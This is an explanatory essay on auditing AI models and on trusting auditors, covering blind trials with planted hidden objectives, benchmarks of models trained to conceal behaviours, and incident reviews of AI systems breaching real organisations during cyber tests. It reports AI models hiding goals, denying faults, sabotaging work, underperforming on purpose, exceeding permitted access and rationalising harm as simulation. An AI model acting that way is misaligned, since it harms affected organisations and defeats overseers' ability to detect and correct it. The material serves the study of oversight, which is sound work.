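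The comparison has other gaps. Within one conversation, a model's earlier explanation is part of its input, so the model can stay consistent with it even if it was false. Chater and Myers also count self-correction when prompted in a system's favour, but a sycophantic model will change its answer when prompted too, even if the first one was right. And a person who lies under questioning risks their reputation, while a model may not remember the conversation the next day.

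In one respect, though, a model is easier to test than a person. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant's age affected a recommendation. A loan officer who sees the same application twice with different ages will notice, so the bank can only ask what difference the age made. With an AI system, the bank can submit each version a hundred times, in separate conversations, and compare the recommendations without asking the system for its reasons.

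## How well do audits find hidden faults in a model?

Unlike a bank checking whether age affects its loan recommendations, someone auditing a new model often doesn't know what fault to look for, or whether there is one. Auditors therefore combine several methods, such as talking to the model, searching its training data and reading its activations. The number of faults they find is a poor measure of their skill, because nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers get around this with auditing trials, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another investigates without knowing what the fault is.

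### The first trial

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot that pursues high scores will sometimes do things that neither its developers nor its users want.

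As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise, the researchers instilled this aim in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as not advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The model also acted on preferences it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

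Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden aim, the fastest in about 90 minutes. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the aim.

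The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the trial can't show which mattered more. Its failure might also have been bad luck, since only one team worked without them. The training data certainly helped, because it contained the Oxford documents, and anyone who searched it for "reward model" could find the fault described there. Auditors of a real model can't expect its training data to include such a description.

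### Automated auditors

People who know the answer can't repeat a blind trial, so researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh as often as needed. Anthropic has also released an open-source replication of the flawed model for others to investigate.

In 2025 Bricken and colleagues had agents audit the model from the first trial. The agents could find the model's hidden fault when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not when the autoencoder's training data left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for text that revealed the fault.

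Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text, could do better without that help. They left the Oxford documents out of the tool's training data and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original trial. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with the text descriptions, but no access to the model's training data, succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that identified this as a known reward-model bias.

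That is a clear improvement, although most audits still failed. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, ten runs have about a 75% chance ($1 - 0.87^{10}$) of producing at least one correct report. But the developer of a real model would also have eight or nine wrong reports and no known answer to check the reports against.

More access did not always help either. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search data from every stage. The agents with more data expected the fault to come from the later stages and spent most of their time searching the data from those stages.

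### Fifty-six flawed models

Testing which kinds of fault are easy to find takes more than one flawed model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught half the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a more effective method for half of them.

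An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives its success rate across all the models for some of the tools.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
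| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the auditor's tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester, on its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Replies after a change to the activations meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

The auditor could detect some behaviours through ordinary conversation. In 60 of 64 runs, it used chat alone to identify the models that withheld information from users who might harm animals. It did worse with the models that deferred to users who were wrong, identifying them in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 when it also had Petri's results. But having those results reduced its success on the animal-welfare behaviour from 60 runs to 37, because it relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

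Behaviours that appeared only in particular circumstances were often harder to find. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder added, and 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The auditor rarely noticed this from chat, and no tool for reading or altering activations helped. But when a tool made the model write messages as the user, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

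How a model had been trained also made a large difference. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the less effective training against admitting it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the more effective training. No tool beat ordinary chat on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

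Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often had the evidence it needed but failed to use it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. The attempt to make models more honest led some to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably make fewer such mistakes, so these rates may understate what the same tools could achieve now.

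### Do auditors need to see inside the model?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs will miss too much. These auditors can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, and they can't tell which part of the system caused a result. Auditors with white-box access, which includes the model's internals, can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, study the activations, and train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to materials such as the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

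*AuditBench* seems to contradict this, since its three most successful tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models that had the more effective training against admitting their faults.

This is only a partial test of Casper's argument. The white-box tools did not include further training of the model or a calculated search for inputs that cause failures. The successful black-box tools also required more control than an ordinary chat window gives, because the auditor had to choose the first words of the model's reply or remove the chat format. Even the best tool failed in 42% of runs, so the results are weak evidence that black-box access is sufficient. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a trial by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to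 identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The evidence for outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, is stronger. In the trials with the reward-model fault, auditors did well when they could search the right training data and badly when they couldn't. An auditor who had to choose between a model's weights and its training data might reasonably choose the data, although the planted documents made the data look more useful in these trials than it would usually be.

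### What a clean audit shows

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a company testing its models before release, that 10% of models have a hidden fault and that an audit catches 80% of those, but that it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault and 20 of those pass the audit. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 875 chance of being faulty, or about 2.3%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a fault, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

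$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{\pi(1-c)}{\pi(1-c) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If the audit catches half of the faulty models, a model that passes still has about a 5.5% chance of being faulty. At the 22.2% catch rate for the hardest group in *AuditBench*, that chance is about 8.3%, so a clean audit would hardly change anyone's opinion of the model.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on the risk that remains after a clean result. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% increases that risk from 2.3% to 2.7%. The rate matters much more when the audit reports a fault. With an 80% catch rate, such a report is right 64% of the time if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 31% of the time if it is 20%.

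A second audit with the same 80% catch rate would reduce the remaining risk to about 0.5% if its misses were independent of the first audit's. The large differences between groups of models in *AuditBench* suggest that the misses would not be independent, because a model that is hard to audit once is likely to be hard to audit again.

*AuditBench* can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind trial of Anthropic's own procedure that included sound models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without that training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified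 all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but the average scores and the overall summary did not reflect it. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

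Five models are too few to estimate the catch rate or the false-alarm rate well. With three out of three saboteurs caught, the true catch rate could still be as low as about 37%, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. With no false alarms on two sound models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 78%. Treutlein and colleagues also stress that they did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the trial tested the easiest version of the problem.

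### Why nobody knows the catch rate for real faults

To measure how many real faults audits catch, researchers would need a list of real faults that includes the ones every audit missed. As a substitute, they plant faults in models, but these may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal representations, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Researchers also tend to plant faults they can describe in a sentence, because they have to score the auditors' guesses. Auditors in a trial also have good reason to keep looking, since they know someone has probably planted a fault.

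Some planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to admit their behaviour, while a model with a real fault might admit to it when asked. The benchmark therefore doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit on the catch rate for real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of flawed model, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

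### Investigations after real incidents

Audits can also be tested against unplanted faults that have already caused harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

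Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Without the saved transcripts, the incidents might never have been discovered.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found an incident that the July search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely than before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a catch rate as low as about 47%, and the four may have been unusually easy to recognise.

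Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. By then, its researchers had replayed the incidents by returning a model to a chosen point in the transcript, changing one piece of information and letting it continue.

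Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The replays showed fairly clearly that its behaviour depended much more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the target was real. In unaltered replays, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding it brought the rate to zero.

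In another incident, an internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign about its newer models. But when researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck, which nobody could have known from a single transcript.

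In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. This is good evidence that its reasoning was biased, but it is still uncertain whether the model sincerely believed that it was in a simulation. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where it wrote about a simulation, but Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

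Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The fault was easy to find once the auditors knew what situation to create. The percentages are less reliable, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the test was a simulation.

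The earlier tests may have shown a slight sign of the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic released the version without this training, which employees found more usable. That version had scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. The company now thinks leaving out the training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment, though it has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

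Anthropic carried out these investigations on its own models. In September it announced an agreement for METR to conduct an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wide access to the transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information.

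## Why should outsiders believe an auditor?

METR's investigators can read Anthropic's transcripts and talk to its employees, but the public will see only what METR publishes. Most people who depend on AI systems will never inspect a model, so they have to decide whether to believe someone who has. Their trust can be warranted only if the auditor would probably have found and reported any serious fault.

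### Choosing whom to believe

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. Each had good reason to think that the others had good reasons for what they believed. A physicist who refused to rely on colleagues would know less without being any more rational.

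Laypeople also have to choose between experts who disagree. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes evidence they can use without being experts themselves: how well each expert answers the other's objections, whether other experts agree, what credentials the experts hold, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, because a hundred followers who repeat whatever their teacher says add no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

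AI auditors have short track records, and the faults they miss may never come to light, so outsiders have to judge auditors more by the conditions under which they work. An auditor needs competence and access to find faults, and independence and the right to publish to tell others about them. Penalties for error give the auditor a reason to be careful.

An auditor who finds faults but keeps quiet about them is little use to outsiders. Take the earlier example in which 10% of models have a hidden fault ($\pi$), and an audit catches 80% of those ($c$) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones ($f$). Now suppose the auditor publishes only a share $r$ of its alarms and otherwise issues a clean report:

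$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{\pi(1-rc)}{\pi(1-rc) + (1-\pi)(1-rf)}$$

If the auditor publishes every alarm, a model with a clean report has a 2.3% chance of being faulty. If the auditor publishes half of them, the chance is 6.4%, and if it publishes none, the chance is 10%, the same as with no audit. Readers can't estimate $r$, the share of alarms published, from a clean report, because an auditor that withheld an alarm would write the same report as one that had none to publish.

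### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed plan for meeting these conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable AI systems. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Much of what they could publish takes expertise to interpret, and a company that assesses itself has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can use.

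They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor checked and how much it took on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its written reasoning; a little internal information | Tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
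| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety cases, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; looking for deliberate underperformance by the model; interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
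| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; short-notice inspections | Several independent teams; checks on the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues judged that the best practice of the time reached level 1, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first audits to do so. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, though they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 with enough investment. They estimated that audits would cost roughly $300,000 for the cheapest at level 1 and up to several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

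A level-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so someone who relies on its report is still largely trusting the company. The levels describe an audit's effort and access, not how well it works. Nobody has measured how many more faults a level-2 audit finds than a level-1 audit, and extra access did not always help the automated auditors in the trials described earlier. Goldman would also have readers ask who stands to gain. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and wider auditing would bring those organisations more work. Readers therefore have reason to check the argument carefully, though the co-authors' interest doesn't make it wrong.

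### Auditing whole companies, and letting findings expire

An accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. A company may run internal research models with broader permissions than its public chatbot, so an auditor who examined only the chatbot could miss the greater danger. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently inside an agent that uses many tools. Safeguards on a public product offer little protection if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server and run it without them. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

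The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 strengthened their case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. METR had already tried assessing companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. But the companies decided which of this confidential information METR could publish.

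Audit findings go out of date because developers keep changing their systems. They may give a model a new tool or loosen a filter without touching its weights. Suppose a company changes something every week, and each change has a 2% chance of making an audit's conclusion false. After a year, the chance the conclusion still holds is about 35% ($0.98^{52}$). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or incident, and leave fast-changing behaviour to automated monitoring. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

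### How audits failed elsewhere

Volkswagen's test-recognising software began to come to light in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road and found one of the company's cars emitting up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Under the proposal, auditors should guard against this kind of cheating by testing under realistic conditions and, from level 2, by confirming that the model they tested is the one customers use. These safeguards would work against a company that submitted a specially prepared model, but less well against a model that had learned to recognise tests, perhaps without its developer's knowledge. The West Virginia researchers could also test a car without Volkswagen's permission, whereas nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's consent.

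The main problem at the energy company Enron was its auditor's lack of independence. Enron hid debts and inflated its profits until it collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting. Andersen had also helped design some of the work it audited. Brundage and colleagues would separate auditing from consulting and require a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits.

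They would also stop auditors from depending heavily on one client. Other industries often limit each client to 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and there are few such developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, which would weaken the safeguard.

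Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can happen when the companies under review choose and pay their reviewers. Banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasting explains part of that failure, but the agencies had little financial reason to forecast more cautiously.

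The weakest part of the proposal is how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, but they concede that an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. The audited company could fund the audit itself below level 3. From level 3 up, the money would have to come from someone else. They mention insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as possible sources, but recommend none, because there is little evidence about which would work.

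Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. An AI audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, but random assignment and central payment would be possible for AI too.

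### Who audits frontier models in late 2026

Some AI assessors avoid the payment problem by working for free. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. But an unpaid assessor still depends on the company for access, and may lose it if its findings embarrass the company.

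The terms of access differ between companies. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators similar access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability startup Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

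Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one assessor's terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts, without payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls the rest of its report and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that make whole-company audits necessary. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the unredacted findings.

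According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining training, testing and internal use. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. That right is valuable because readers who know what an auditor could not see or publish can give a clean report less weight.

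Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the four pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's six-week pilot is closer in length to assurance level 1, while Apollo's has some features of level 2. None of the pilots covers the whole company.

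### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors inside a company also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of respondents felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

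OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on October 1, 2026, raised a similar worry. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

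Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the company had been developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni had discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other companies, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. She said that she had asked OpenAI to remove the access, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

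Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful work with an auditor. Whoever is right, employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell auditors less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

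### What governments require

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like a licence in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on July 1. The government can therefore act on what it finds, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. When a model comes out, the public can infer only that the government did not stop it, and does not know what anyone tested.

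California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. California also requires them to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but neither law, as enacted, required an independent audit. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that such rules set few substantive standards, so an auditor may have little to check a company against except its own policies.

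The European Union comes closer to requiring audits. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but according to Brundage and colleagues, companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The exception for companies that can't find an assessor could also matter a great deal, because the same paper estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

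### Who audits the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect financial auditors. The new body would set standards, repeat some audits with the same access and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Governments would approve its standards and could appoint members of its board. But government oversight can fail too. The US aviation regulator, which was supposed to be a check on Boeing, let the company certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself.

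The people who check an auditor don't have to be more trustworthy than the auditor. If they did, they would need still more trustworthy checkers of their own, and the chain would either never end or end with someone whom people simply had to believe. A rival auditor, a journalist, an insurer or a whistleblower can expose an auditor's mistake if they have different evidence and a reason to speak up. An overseer also doesn't have to repeat every audit. If it repeats one in ten, chosen at random, an auditor who has softened ten reports has about a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of having at least one of them re-examined.

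This is better than faith as long as mistakes can come to light and have consequences for the auditor. It works less well when the checkers share a weakness. A second auditor with the same access will miss whatever the company hid from the first, and auditors who depend on the same few companies may all be reluctant to offend them.

Outsiders can test auditors to some extent without knowing the truth about a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors who receive the same evidence reach the same conclusion. If two of them contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Outsiders could also compare auditors' published conclusions with later incidents, much as Goldman's layperson checks a predicted eclipse by waiting for it. This works only if auditors make claims that could turn out to be false. A typical level-1 conclusion, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence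 of a dangerous ability, would remain true even if the model used that ability the following month.

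## Do explanations help people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

An audit covers a system as a whole, but a user has to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Many systems offer explanations, such as a list of the features that raised a house's estimated price, to help users accept good answers and reject bad ones. In most experiments, explanations have either made little difference or made people accept more advice, both good and bad. They have worked best when they gave people something they could check for themselves.

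### Measuring good and bad switches

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. The researchers record whether people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right, and whether people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

Suppose a person was wrong and the AI right on 50 questions, and the person switched to the right answer on 35 of them. On another 20 questions the person was right and the AI wrong, and the person held firm on 8. The two scores are

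$$\frac{35}{50} = 0.70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

A person who always took the AI's advice when it was right and never when it was wrong would score 1 on both. Someone who always takes the advice scores 1 and 0, someone who never takes it scores 0 and 1, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 0.5 on each. In these last three cases the scores add up to about 1, because the person is as likely to accept bad advice as good. The person in the example accepted 70% of the AI's suggestions when it was right and 60% when it was wrong. Their scores add up to 1.10, so they were only slightly better than a coin at telling good advice from bad. The advice still improved 35 answers and spoiled only 12, mainly because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

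A simpler measure is how often people's final answers match the AI's, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that this can't separate influence from coincidence. Someone who ignored the AI would still match it whenever the two happened to agree. Schemmer's scores avoid this problem by leaving out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. But they require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which few chatbot users do. Seeing the advice first can lead people to follow more of its errors, as in Agudo's experiment, so studies that ask for an answer first may understate overreliance in ordinary use.

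A trust questionnaire doesn't measure whether people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. People usually rate a system once, after they have finished, so a single score covers both kinds of answer. If an explanation makes people accept more answers, right or wrong, their trust ratings will probably rise even though they are no better at spotting errors. Satisfaction is no better a guide. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose a car using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. People found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

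### The early experiments

In 2021 two teams cast doubt on whether explanations improve reliance. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

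Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Many of the participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its estimates, and others saw only the estimates. People who saw a simple calculation could better predict the model's estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. Seeing the calculation also made people less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

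Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) then found conditions under which explanations do help. For *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain. This can be written as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile if

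$$q \, d \, L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ is the cost of acting on bad advice, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and a mistake costs $50. Checking is then worth $4 on average, so a person who values the effort at $10 will skip it. If an explanation reduces the effort to $2, the same person should check.

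The results fitted this account. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. Explanations that took more effort to understand helped less, and people relied on the AI more carefully when more money was at stake. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it works. Most explanations of a medical diagnosis or a loan decision don't make the AI's answer so easy to check.

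### The average effect of an explanation

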